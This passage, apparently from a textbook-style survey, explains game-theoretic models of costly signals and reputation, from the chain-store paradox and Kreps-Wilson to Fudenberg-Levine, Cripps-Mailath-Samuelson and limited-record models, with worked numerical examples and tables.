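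Even a signal that separates the types fails if the receiver doesn't understand it. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) randomly gave some senders high resolve and let senders pay a sunk cost to signal it. Those with high resolve paid more often, as the theory predicts. But receivers gave way less often than senders expected. They were about equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid, even though the payment was large enough to separate the types in equilibrium.

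In his later study, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatens war over territory. Each participant read about one of the four mechanisms, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | Average rating at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 |
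|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three mechanisms, a low cost made threats no more credible than no cost. This may explain the earlier result, since the senders in that study had also paid 2 on a scale of 10. High sunk costs and high penalties for backing down made threats more credible. The evidence for instalments was weaker, and the difference between no cost and a high cost could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs made threats more credible with each increase in cost.

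Ratings for threats with no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, although zero cost should mean the same thing under every mechanism. The wording alone evidently changed how participants judged the threat, so the rows are hard to compare with one another. Differences within each row are more reliable.

These participants had no war to avoid and no experience of diplomacy. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment that included members of the Israeli parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how the politicians judged a leader's resolve, as they did for the public. This makes it less likely that costly signals work only in theory, but judging a threat more credible in a survey is easier than giving up territory because of it. These experiments also deliberately left out what a state did in earlier crises,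 which may affect how a rival reads its next threat.

### Committing to a signal in advance

In the models so far, each state knows its own resolve when it chooses its signal. Sawada and colleagues ask what changes if a state can adopt a binding rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule specifies which costly action the state must take if it turns out to be resolved and which if it doesn't, but leaves it free to fight or back down.

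Because the rule prevents imitation, the signal's cost no longer has to. The two types only have to act in visibly different ways, so the state can use the least costly action that a rival would notice. In the island example, a resolved state had to bear a cost of 2. If the least costly noticeable action costs 0.1, the rule can require only resolved states to take it.

When a state is more likely than not to be resolved, it can save more by reversing the rule. Suppose the chance is nine in ten. Ordinary sunk-cost signalling would cost the state 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and the rule would reduce this to 0.09. If the rule instead made the unresolved type spend 0.1, the average would fall to 0.01, and spending would reveal that the state won't fight. An unresolved state that already knew its type would never choose to spend the money, so the rule has to be binding.

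Tying hands still gives the defender more on average than the rule if a leader can create a penalty for backing down that is large enough to stop bluffing or make a state that lacks resolve fight. If the available penalties are too small, the rule does better and leads to fewer wars. The rule saves money compared with ordinary sunk-cost signals but doesn't change the chance of war.

These results assume that the defender gains on average by revealing its resolve. Sawada and colleagues show that this holds under several common assumptions about rivals, provided that they value the prize enough compared with the cost of war. It can fail if uncertainty alone would deter most rivals, in which case the defender would do better to reveal nothing.

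It is harder to say who could enforce such a rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws or automated systems, and point to the American DEFCON scale, which links levels of threat to military preparations. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Russians would notice immediately if American forces reduced their alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. Such preparations are visible and costly, but a president can order them for his own reasons.

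A binding rule would also need someone to determine honestly whether the government was resolved. An unresolved government would want a report that it was resolved, and a rival would have to believe that the government couldn't interfere. Sawada and colleagues leave for later research the case where a government can sometimes change the plan or override the algorithm.

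## How a reputation for toughness is built

A government that can't bind itself by a rule may hope that its record will have the same effect. Fighting for a worthless island may deter rivals from attacking its valuable ones later. Likewise, a firm may cut its prices to ruin one new competitor and discourage others from entering the market. Game theorists found this intuitive idea surprisingly hard to justify.

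### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten explained the difficulty with a story about a chain store with a branch in each of several towns. In each town, one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain store can give way and share the market, or it can fight by cutting prices until both lose money.

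Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave the game the following payoffs, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1. The chain store is the incumbent and the competitor is the entrant.

| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent gives way | b | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

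Suppose a is 2, b is ½ and there are 20 towns. If a fight in the first town scared off the other 19 competitors, the incumbent would lose 1 and gain 38.

Game theorists use backward induction to check whether the threat works, starting with the last town. There are no later competitors to deter, so the incumbent gives way and earns 0 rather than fight and lose 1. The last entrant foresees this and comes in. In the nineteenth town, the incumbent knows that the last entrant will come in whatever happens now, so it would again lose 1 by fighting and achieve nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors come in, and the incumbent never fights and earns nothing.

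The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the incumbent plans to fight every entrant and nobody enters. But the incumbent would not fight the last entrant if that entrant actually came in, so the plan is not credible, just as the receiver's threat to blow up the world is not.

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, accepted that the theory gave a clear answer but did not expect well-informed people to follow it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, describes an incumbent that faces 1,000 entrants and has fought each of the first 100. By backward induction, the next entrant should still come in, confident that the incumbent will give way, although the same prediction has just failed 100 times. Selten thought that explaining how people actually behave would need a theory of limited rationality, because they don't reason back from the last entrant as the argument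 requires.

The argument depends on there being a last town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, show that an incumbent facing an endless series of entrants can credibly threaten to fight them all, provided it cares enough about future profits. But there is also an equilibrium in which every entrant comes in and the incumbent never fights, and there are countless others between these two, so the theory predicts almost nothing. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, notes that a game with an uncertain end still behaves like a finite one if it must stop by some fixed date.

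### A small chance that the incumbent is tough

Kreps and Wilson kept the number of towns finite but made the entrants unsure of the incumbent's payoffs. The incumbent is probably ordinary, with the payoffs in the table. But there is a small chance that it is tough, perhaps because its costs are unusually low or its owner enjoys fighting. A tough incumbent gets 0 by fighting and −1 by giving way, so it fights every entrant. The incumbent's reputation is the probability that entrants assign to its being tough.

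If the incumbent gives way once, the entrants learn that it is ordinary. Selten's argument then applies to all the remaining towns, and the incumbent earns nothing more. An ordinary incumbent therefore has a reason to fight that it lacked before, though that reason may not last through every town.

An entrant gains b by coming in but loses 1 if the incumbent fights, so he stays out if the chance of a fight is greater than b. In the last town, only a tough incumbent fights, so the last entrant stays out if the incumbent's reputation, p, is greater than b.

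When two entrants are left and p is below b, an ordinary incumbent must fight some of the time, with the probability at which a fight raises its reputation to b and leaves the last entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. If it were certain to fight, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the incumbent would have fought for no benefit. If it were certain to give way, a fight would prove that the incumbent was tough and the last entrant would stay out, so an ordinary incumbent would gain by fighting.

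By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is p divided by the overall chance of a fight. For the result to equal b, that chance must be p/b. The current entrant stays out if the chance of a fight is above b, which means

p/b > b, or p > b².

Each additional entrant adds one more step of this kind. With n entrants left, including the one now deciding, he stays out if

p > bⁿ.

This threshold shrinks quickly as n grows, so even a poor reputation is enough when many entrants remain. The ordinary incumbent's plan follows from the same calculation. If its reputation is at least bⁿ⁻¹, it would fight for certain. If its reputation is lower and more than one entrant remains, it fights with probability

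p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) ÷ [(1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹],

and a fight then raises its reputation to bⁿ⁻¹. An entrant who finds the reputation exactly at his threshold stays out with probability 1/a. The ordinary incumbent's expected gain from him is then a × 1/a = 1, which is what the previous fight cost, so it is willing to randomise.

### The last few towns

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which the incumbent starts with a reputation of 1/10 and b is 1/2. The table follows the game to its end if the incumbent fights every entrant.

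| Entrants left | Reputation that would make the entrant indifferent | Incumbent's reputation | What the entrant does | Chance that an ordinary incumbent would fight | Reputation after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/10 | Stays out | 1 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/10 | Stays out | 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | Comes in | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Randomises | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, if there was a fight in the previous town | Randomises | 0 | 1 |

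With five entrants left, both types would fight, so a fight would leave the reputation at 1/10. If a = 2, an ordinary incumbent that fought would lose 1, earn 2 when the next entrant stayed out, and expect nothing from the last three, for an expected total of 1. Giving way would leave it with 0, so it would fight.

With four entrants left, an ordinary incumbent would fight with probability 7/9, so the overall chance of a fight is 1/10 + 9/10 × 7/9, or 80 per cent. An entrant who came in would expect to lose 0.3, so he stays out. Since he doesn't test the incumbent, its reputation is still 1/10 when the next entrant decides.

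That entrant comes in, because the overall chance of a fight has fallen to 40 per cent. An ordinary incumbent gives way two times in three, and the last two entrants then come in unopposed. If the incumbent fights, its reputation rises to 1/4, and the next entrant is indifferent between coming in and staying out. When a = 2, he stays out half the time. If he stays out, the incumbent's reputation remains at 1/4, and the last entrant comes in because 1/4 is below 1/2.

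With 20 towns, 17 entrants stay out and an ordinary incumbent earns 34. If the entrants had known for certain that it was ordinary, it would have earned nothing. Adding towns wouldn't increase the number of entrants who come in, so the incumbent's average profit per town would approach the full 2.

A much smaller chance that the incumbent is tough deters entry almost as well. Kreps and Wilson note that if the chance is one in a thousand, entrants still stay out as long as more than ten remain, because halving 1 ten times gives 1/1,024. Likewise, a chance of one in a million would keep entrants out until 19 were left. The temptation to enter, b, matters more than the initial chance of toughness. If b were 0.9 instead of ½, an incumbent with a reputation of 1/10 would keep entrants out only while at least 22 remained, so in a chain of 20 towns the first competitor would enter.

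### Fighting as a signal

Compared with giving way, fighting leaves an ordinary incumbent worse off by 1 and a tough one better off by 1. Fighting therefore meets the single-crossing condition, as education did in Spence's job market. Spence saw costly signals as a substitute for reputation, but an incumbent that faces many entrants needs them to build its reputation, which depends on fights that would cost an ordinary incumbent money.

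How much entrants can learn from a fight changes over time. Early on, an ordinary incumbent has so much to protect that it would fight as readily as a tough one. This is a pooling equilibrium, so entrants would learn nothing from a fight. Near the end, ordinary incumbents fight only sometimes, so each fight strengthens the incumbent's reputation for toughness. The last entrant to come in learns the incumbent's type for certain, but by then nobody can use the information.

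In the early towns no fight takes place. The incumbent keeps out 17 competitors with the reputation it started with, because they correctly expect it to fight if they entered. Someone who looked only at its record would find no past fights to explain why nobody had challenged it.

As in other signalling games, the result depends partly on what players believe after an unexpected move. Suppose there are two entrants, a is 2, b is ½, and the incumbent is tough with probability 2/3. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium in which both types of incumbent give way to the first entrant, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. They rule this out by requiring that fighting never lower an incumbent's reputation, and show that the outcome is then unique except in borderline cases.

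The intuitive criterion leads to the same conclusion. An ordinary incumbent earns 2 in that equilibrium and could earn at most 1 by fighting, whatever the last entrant believed. A tough incumbent earns 1 and could earn 2 by fighting. The last entrant should therefore conclude that an incumbent who fights is tough.

An incumbent must also be patient enough to fight for later profits. If a is 2 and the incumbent values profit in the next town at less than a third of the same profit now, it gives way to the first entrant. Its reputation then deters entrants only if that reputation is above b, as in a game with a single town.

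Kreps and Wilson admit that reputation is unusually easy to destroy in their model, and they conclude that a reputation seems more powerful when it is more fragile. If an incumbent could give way once and then recover its reputation, it would have less to lose, and entrants would have more reason to test it.

Kreps and Wilson's model also changes economists' earlier advice to firms that want to keep competitors out. Spence and Avinash Dixit had studied how a firm could invest in advance, for example in spare capacity, to make fighting its most profitable response, which is a commitment in Schelling's sense. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a firm that faces repeated challenges needs only enough capacity to be able to fight, provided entrants think fighting might be profitable for it.

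### When everyone knows the incumbent is ordinary

Milgrom and Roberts reached similar results with a richer model. Fighting costs some incumbents more than others, but almost all would rather share any single market than fight over it. Entrants see a tiny probability that the incumbent follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and a tiny probability that it follows a fixed rule of never fighting. Entrants also differ, since some have better uses for their money than others.

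An incumbent in this model fights if its cost of fighting is below a limit, which is higher when more markets are still under threat. Each fight shows later entrants that the incumbent either has a low cost or always fights. Unlike in Kreps and Wilson's game, some entrants may come in early because their alternatives are so poor that they will risk a fight.

Milgrom and Roberts calculate a limit on how many entrants would challenge an incumbent that fought every time. Suppose an entrant makes 1 if the incumbent shares the market and 0 if the incumbent fights, and could make at least 0.75 elsewhere. The entrant comes in only if the chance of a fight seems to be below one quarter. If the incumbent then fights, later entrants use Bayes' rule to update the probability that it always fights, which at least quadruples. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, it can quadruple only four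 times without exceeding 1, so at most four entrants come in, whether there are 20 markets or 20,000. The limit is nine if the probability starts at one in a million, and 14 if it starts at one in a billion.

Entrants may have good reasons for such doubts. The firm might be protecting something outside these markets, or have made a commitment they can't see. Its managers might disagree, so that its decisions don't serve a single aim. Or the firm might believe that fighting will frighten people.

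Milgrom and Roberts show with a small example that the threat can work even when everyone knows that the incumbent is ordinary, if this isn't common knowledge. Selten's argument requires it to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

There are two entrants and three equally likely situations. The first entrant always knows which situation he is in.

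| Situation | The incumbent | What the last entrant knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always fights | It is A or B |
| B | Is ordinary | It is A or B |
| C | Is ordinary | It is C |

An ordinary incumbent knows that it is ordinary but can't tell B from C, so it doesn't know whether the last entrant knows this too. The incumbent earns 1 if an entrant stays out. If one enters, the incumbent earns 0 by sharing the market and −0.2 by fighting. An entrant earns 0.8 by staying out, 1 if it enters and the incumbent shares, and 0 if it enters and the incumbent fights.

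Suppose the first entrant comes in and the incumbent is ordinary. If the incumbent gives way, the last entrant learns that it is ordinary and comes in too, so the incumbent earns 0. If it fights, the outcome depends on the situation. In C, the last entrant comes in anyway, and the incumbent ends up with −0.2. In B, the last entrant still can't rule out A. Coming in would give him an even chance of 1 or 0, an average of 0.5, so he stays out for a certain 0.8, and the incumbent also ends up with 0.8. Fighting therefore earns the incumbent 0.3 on average, more than the 0 from giving way, so it fights.

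The first entrant foresees this and stays out. He does so even in C, where he, the incumbent and the last entrant all know that the incumbent is ordinary, because the incumbent would still fight him in case the last entrant is unsure.

### When the challenger has a reputation too

Kreps and Wilson also studied a game in which a single competitor can challenge the same incumbent repeatedly, and neither knows whether the other is tough. A tough challenger prefers to be in the market even if the incumbent always fights. An ordinary one would leave if it were sure of a fight, but it may stay in the hope that the incumbent will give up first.

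Suppose the contest lasts 100 weeks. During a price war, the incumbent loses 1 a week and the challenger loses ½. If an ordinary challenger leaves, it reveals its type, and the incumbent earns 2 a week for the remaining weeks. If the incumbent gives way, the challenger earns ½ a week instead. Each side thinks there is a one in ten chance that the other is tough.

Kreps and Wilson solve an approximate version of this game in which the players can stop at any moment. While the war lasts, the incumbent's reputation p and the challenger's reputation q satisfy

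p = q^(a(1 − b)/b).

With a = 2 and b = ½, this becomes p = q². The challenger's reputation therefore has to be about 0.32 to match the incumbent's 0.1. It starts at only 0.1, so the overall chance that the challenger backs down at once is about 68 per cent. If it enters instead, its reputation jumps to 0.32 and the war begins. The two start with equal reputations, but the incumbent has the advantage because it values victory at twice the cost of a week of fighting, while the challenger values victory at just the cost of a week.

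If the challenger had started with a reputation of ½, the incumbent would have been the one to give way immediately, with a probability of 60 per cent.

Once the war has begun, ordinary players on both sides are indifferent between giving up and holding on. With 100 weeks left, the incumbent would gain 200 if the challenger left, and it pays 1 a week to wait, so the chance that the challenger leaves that week must be about 1 in 200. The challenger would gain 50 and pays ½ a week, so the chance that the incumbent gives up that week must be about 1 in 100. These chances rise as time runs out, because there is less left to win. With ten weeks to go, every ordinary player has given up, so if both sides are still fighting, both are tough.

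Biologists and economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Each player keeps fighting because the other might be about to stop, so both can lose a lot, even when both are probably ordinary and would have been better off if either had given up at the start.

The war depends on both sides having a future to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a series of identical challengers, each with only one chance to enter. Each challenger has little reason to pretend to be tough, since any benefit would go to later challengers. If the first challenger is ordinary, it nearly always stays out. An ordinary incumbent will often fight the first few challengers that do enter, because otherwise ordinary challengers would start entering too.

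### A reputation for cooperation

The same reasoning can sustain a reputation for cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

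Repeating the game 1,000 times doesn't lead players to cooperate if they reason backwards. They will defect in the last round whatever has happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Yet people who play such games in experiments often cooperate for a while.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that one player, here called Ann, might be able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The other player, Bob, thinks there is a one in ten chance that Ann is limited to this strategy.

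If Ann ever departs from tit-for-tat, Bob will know that she is ordinary, and both will defect for the rest of the game. An ordinary Ann therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, as an ordinary incumbent has a reason to fight. Bob has a reason to give her the chance. With 100 rounds left, he could cooperate until she defects and then defect for ever. He would earn 100 if she plays tit-for-tat, and if she is ordinary he would lose at most 1. On average he can therefore expect at least

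0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1,

whereas constant defection on both sides would give him nothing.

Using steps like these, Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs above, both players cooperate as long as more than 73 rounds remain, leaving aside equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they cooperate in at least the first 927. They probably cooperate for longer, because the limit is loose. If Bob were certain that Ann played tit-for-tat, he would defect only in the last round, but the formula would still allow defection in the last ten.

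A reputation for cooperation, unlike one for toughness, also benefits its audience. Even if Bob knows that Ann is ordinary, she keeps imitating tit-for-tat as long as she isn't sure that he knows, and he pretends to be deceived, because he earns more that way. An entrant who knows that an incumbent is ordinary gains nothing by pretending not to know, and stays out only if he expects a fight.

Cooperation also depends on what the players are unsure about. Suppose Bob thinks Ann might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates, so that defecting against him would not be worth 1.5 to her. If Ann knows that Bob has the ordinary payoffs, both players defect in every round. If each has this doubt about the other, they may cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to, because constant defection is still an equilibrium. The possibility that a player follows tit-for-tat has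 a stronger effect because such a player responds to what the other has done.

### Which unusual type to assume

Each of these models assumes a small chance that a player is an unusual type, such as one who always plays tit-for-tat, and the ordinary player then spends most of the game imitating that type. A theorist who assumed a different type might get a different result.

In the chain-store game, for example, Wolitzky notes that a small chance that the incumbent always gives way would change nothing, since an ordinary incumbent gains nothing by imitating that type. Or suppose the only unusual type fights every second entrant and gives way to the others. By imitating this type, an ordinary incumbent could keep out only every second entrant. If it fought one of the others, it would show that it was ordinary, and Selten's argument would apply from then on.

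In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin made the objection precise for games in which all the players are long-lived and move at the same time. Suppose the players could reach an outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the single-round game. Wolitzky explains that a modeller can then invent an unusual strategy, assign it a small probability, and find an equilibrium of a long enough game that comes close to this outcome. A player following the strategy does their part in the desired outcome until anyone deviates, then returns to the single-round equilibrium for good.

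Other small doubts can support just as wide a range of outcomes. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that the players can cooperate if the number of rounds isn't quite common knowledge, but that the same change also makes possible almost any outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure on his own.

Kreps and Wilson wrote that by choosing the initial uncertainty cleverly, a theorist could perhaps obtain any result, and that "nothing in the theory of games" would help with the choice. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had proposed an earlier solution in which each player estimates how likely the others are to make each later move, then chooses the best response. An incumbent who thought that fighting would deter entrants would therefore fight.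 Kreps and Wilson objected that this required arbitrary assumptions about how entrants behave, but conceded that their own solution made arbitrary assumptions about what entrants know.

The objection is stronger against the claim that a small doubt must lead to a reputation for toughness than against the claim that such a reputation can arise, because an entrant would obviously worry about a firm that always fights. Milgrom and Roberts could also add types of firm that never fight, or that fight until a certain number of markets remain and then stop, without changing the general pattern, as long as entrants still thought that the firm might always fight.

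Milgrom and Roberts suggested narrowing the choice by preferring unusual types whose presence would not lead to behaviour that rules them out. Fudenberg and David Levine later allowed many unusual types at once and calculated the least that a patient player could earn. If entrants suspect an incumbent of several fixed habits, it can choose which one to imitate, and it would most like them to expect it to fight every time.

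## What a reputation is worth and why it wears out

An incumbent choosing which habit to imitate would pick the one it would publicly commit to in advance if it could. Economists call this the Stackelberg action, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied leaders and followers in 1934. The payoff from it is called the Stackelberg payoff. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved that a patient enough player can count on earning nearly this payoff, however small the chance that it is committed to the action.

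### The guarantee

In their model, one long-lived player meets an endless series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and has seen everything that happened before. Let u(a, b) be the long-lived player's payoff when it takes action a and the opponent responds with b, and let B(a) be the set of the opponent's best responses to a. The Stackelberg payoff is

u* = max over a of [min over b in B(a) of u(a, b)],

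and the Stackelberg action, a*, is the action that achieves it. In the chain-store game a* is to fight, and u* is what the incumbent earns when an entrant stays out.

The discount factor δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, measures the player's patience. Let μ be the probability that opponents initially assign to the player being a commitment type who always takes a*. By the theorem, if μ is above zero, then for any margin ε > 0, an ordinary player whose δ is close enough to 1 earns an average of at least u* − ε in every Nash equilibrium.

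The proof counts surprises, much as Milgrom and Roberts did to limit the number of challengers in their model. Suppose the chain store faces entrants for ever, with the earlier payoffs of 2 when an entrant stays out and −1 when it fights, and suppose it starts with a reputation of 0.01. As before, an entrant comes in only if he thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half, and a fight divides the incumbent's reputation by that chance. Each entrant who comes in and meets a fight therefore at least doubles the reputation. Six doublings take it from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1, which is impossible. An incumbent that always fights will therefore meet at most six entrants. In general, if observers respond badly only when they give a* a chance of q or less, the number of bad responses is at most

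log μ ÷ log q,

which is 6.6 for μ = 0.01 and q = 0.5.

In the worst case all six come at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round counts for 0.99 as much as the one before, and the first six rounds make up about 6 per cent of the total. The incumbent's average is then at least

0.94 × 2 + 0.06 × (−1) ≈ 1.8.

It can get this much simply by always fighting, so whatever it does in equilibrium must pay at least as well.

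| Discount factor | Guaranteed average if the reputation starts at 1 in 100 (at most 6 fights) | Guaranteed average if it starts at 1 in a million (at most 19 fights) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| 0.99 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| 0.999 | 1.98 | 1.94 |

The negative figure is no guarantee, because the incumbent could earn 0 by giving way. Patience matters more than the starting reputation, since making that reputation 10,000 times smaller adds only 13 fights.

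Fudenberg and Levine's theorem does not require a description of how an ordinary player behaves. It holds as long as observers think the Stackelberg type is possible, whatever other types they also consider possible. This partly answers the objection that a theorist can get any result by choosing the right unusual type. Wolitzky points out that greater patience makes the prediction more precise, whereas in repeated games where types are not in doubt, it usually allows more equilibria.

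The incumbent doesn't have to convince anyone that it is tough, either, only that it will fight.

### High earnings without constant good conduct

The theorem sets a minimum for a patient player's payoff but doesn't specify how the player behaves. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) illustrates the theorem with a firm that chooses how much effort to make while each customer chooses between an expensive product and a cheap one, neither having seen the other's choice.

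| Firm's effort | Payoffs if the customer buys the expensive product | Payoffs if the customer buys the cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| High | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, so in a single round it makes low effort, the customer buys the cheap product, and both get 1. The firm would do better if it could commit to high effort, because customers would then buy the expensive product and it would earn 2. When the game is repeated, a patient firm earns an average of nearly 2 per round in every equilibrium, provided customers think it might be a firm that always makes high effort and can see afterwards whether it did.

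It may earn this with surprisingly little effort. Customers are willing to buy the expensive product as long as the chance of high effort is at least one half. Suppose that in two thirds of rounds the firm makes an effort half the time and customers buy the expensive product. In the remaining third it makes no effort and they buy the cheap one. Its average is

⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ × 1 = 2,

as much as it would earn by always making an effort, although it makes one in only a third of rounds. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, prove that for a very patient firm some equilibrium comes as close as one likes to this pattern, and that no equilibrium has appreciably less effort. Every frequency between one third and always is also possible. A regulator who wants customers to be well served can't assume that a valuable reputation will do the job.

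Li and Pei's formula also implies, oddly, that helping new competitors can raise the minimum frequency of low prices. In their entry game, the incumbent sets its price before it knows whether a rival will enter. Suppose a low price costs it half its profit when nobody enters, and a rival stays out if the chance of a low price is above one half. A patient incumbent then sets low prices at least a third of the time. A subsidy that made rivals enter unless that chance was above 90 per cent would raise the minimum to 82 per cent. A subsidy large enough to make entry worthwhile even against a low price would end the low prices altogether.

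Some firms would do better with an imperfect reputation. If customers believed a firm made an effort slightly more than half the time, they would still buy the expensive product, and the firm would earn nearly 2.5. Mailath explains that a patient firm can earn close to this amount if customers think some firms habitually make an effort that often.

### Conduct that nobody sees

Fudenberg and Levine warn that their result needs modifying when the players don't move at the same time, because observers may then be unable to tell two strategies apart. Suppose people choose whether to enter a restaurant before the cook decides how much care to take. If they expect an ordinary cook to be careless, there is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody goes in. A cook who would have taken great care then has no record to distinguish him from one who wouldn't, however patient he is.

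The chain store escapes this problem because an entrant who doubts its toughness enters the market and sees how the store responds. When doubt keeps observers away, as it does with customers who doubt the cook, they learn nothing, and the player may never get the chance to surprise them.

### When observers see only results

Observers often see an outcome that depends partly on luck. Suppose customers in Mailath's game can't see the restaurant's effort, only whether a meal turned out well. Nine meals in ten are good with high effort, and five in ten with low effort. If customers knew that the restaurant was ordinary, it could earn at most 1.75 on average, however patient it was. To give it a reason to make an effort, customers would sometimes have to switch to the cheap product after a bad meal, even if the cause was bad luck. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a patient restaurant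 can again secure nearly 2 if customers are unsure of its type.

That figure is an average calculated from the start of the game. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that the reputation itself doesn't last. If the restaurant is ordinary, customers are practically certain to discover it in the end. The proof requires that either result can follow from either level of effort, and that enough meals would reveal how often the restaurant chooses each level.

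The better a restaurant's reputation, the less a single lapse hurts it. Suppose customers are 99.9 per cent sure that a restaurant always makes an effort, and think that an ordinary one never does. After a bad meal they are still 99.5 per cent sure, so they keep buying the expensive product. Skipping the effort once saves the restaurant 1 and costs it almost nothing. But if it kept skipping, customers would be only 50 per cent sure after about 14 meals on average.

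Customers could remain unsure forever only if an ordinary restaurant behaved just like a committed one. But if they expected that, they would learn nothing about its type from a bad meal. They would have no reason to change what they bought, so the restaurant would have no reason to make an effort. When customers can see effort directly, a reputation can last, because a single lapse would reveal the restaurant's type and end its reputation at once. Even when results are an imperfect sign of effort, a player can keep a reputation for conduct that would be in its interest anyway.

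The two theorems are consistent because even a patient player gives little weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 500 rounds contributes less than 1 per cent of the restaurant's discounted average payoff. The restaurant can therefore average nearly 2 and still have no reputation left by round 1,000. The loss falls mainly on later customers, and Cripps and colleagues remark that customers may care about their place in the queue.

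### Keeping observers unsure

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a theory of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing observers' doubts. For instance, a restaurant might change hands. Customers who had concluded that the old owner was ordinary would be unsure about the new one, who would then have a reason to impress them.

Even rare changes in type are enough. Wolitzky describes a 2012 result by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson, in which a player's type has a small, constant chance of being redrawn each round. At any point in the game, the player has the same kind of guarantee as one whose starting reputation was the original multiplied by this chance. If the original reputation was 1 in 100 and the chance of a redraw is 1 in 1,000, the product is 1 in 100,000. In the chain-store example, that starting reputation would allow 16 fights instead of six and guarantee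 about 1.55 instead of 1.82.

Reputations can also last because observers don't know a player's full history. In *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014), each newcomer sees only the last few rounds of the long-lived player's conduct. Wolitzky describes a version in which each customer decides how far to trust a firm, and the firm gains more by exploiting a customer who trusts it more.

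Suppose customers can see three rounds back. A customer who sees that the firm exploited someone two rounds ago knows it is opportunistic. He still trusts it a little, because the firm has a reason to behave until the episode drops out of view. Trust rises with each clean round, just fast enough to leave the firm indifferent between exploiting its customer now and waiting. After three clean rounds, the next customer can't distinguish it from a firm that never exploits anyone. The opportunistic firm then exploits him as much as it can, and the cycle starts again.

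Liu and Skrzypacz call the rise in trust a reputation bubble, because customers who know the firm's type profit from it at the expense of later customers who don't. The firm can always rebuild its reputation, which an ordinary incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's model could not do after giving way once.

But short records can also stop a reputation from forming. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020), each buyer sees a seller's last few actions and everything earlier buyers chose. The seller earns 2 a round when buyers trust him and he supplies high quality. When they don't trust him, he earns 0 with low quality and −1 with high quality. Pei constructs equilibria that start with distrust, which lasts until one buyer risks trusting him.

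During this phase, high quality costs the seller 1 and gives him some chance that the next buyer will trust him. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanent trust is worth about 200, so a chance of about 1 in 200 justifies trying high quality. At 0.999, trust is worth about 2,000, and a chance of 1 in 2,000 is enough. A more patient seller will therefore keep trying even if buyers respond more slowly, so patience no longer guarantees him a good payoff. Letting buyers see a few more rounds doesn't solve the problem either.

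Pei finds that a certificate for high-quality goods would restore the guarantee even if a regulator inspected only a small share of goods, as long as nobody could forge the certificate or attach it to bad goods. Telling buyers only which inspected goods were bad would not restore it.

### When a record makes everyone worse off

In the models so far, an ordinary player gains by imitating a type that observers like. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in 2003 that an honest player can be ruined by trying to look different from a type that observers dislike. In their example, some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up, and motorists can't tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs a mechanic did in the past but not whether they were necessary.

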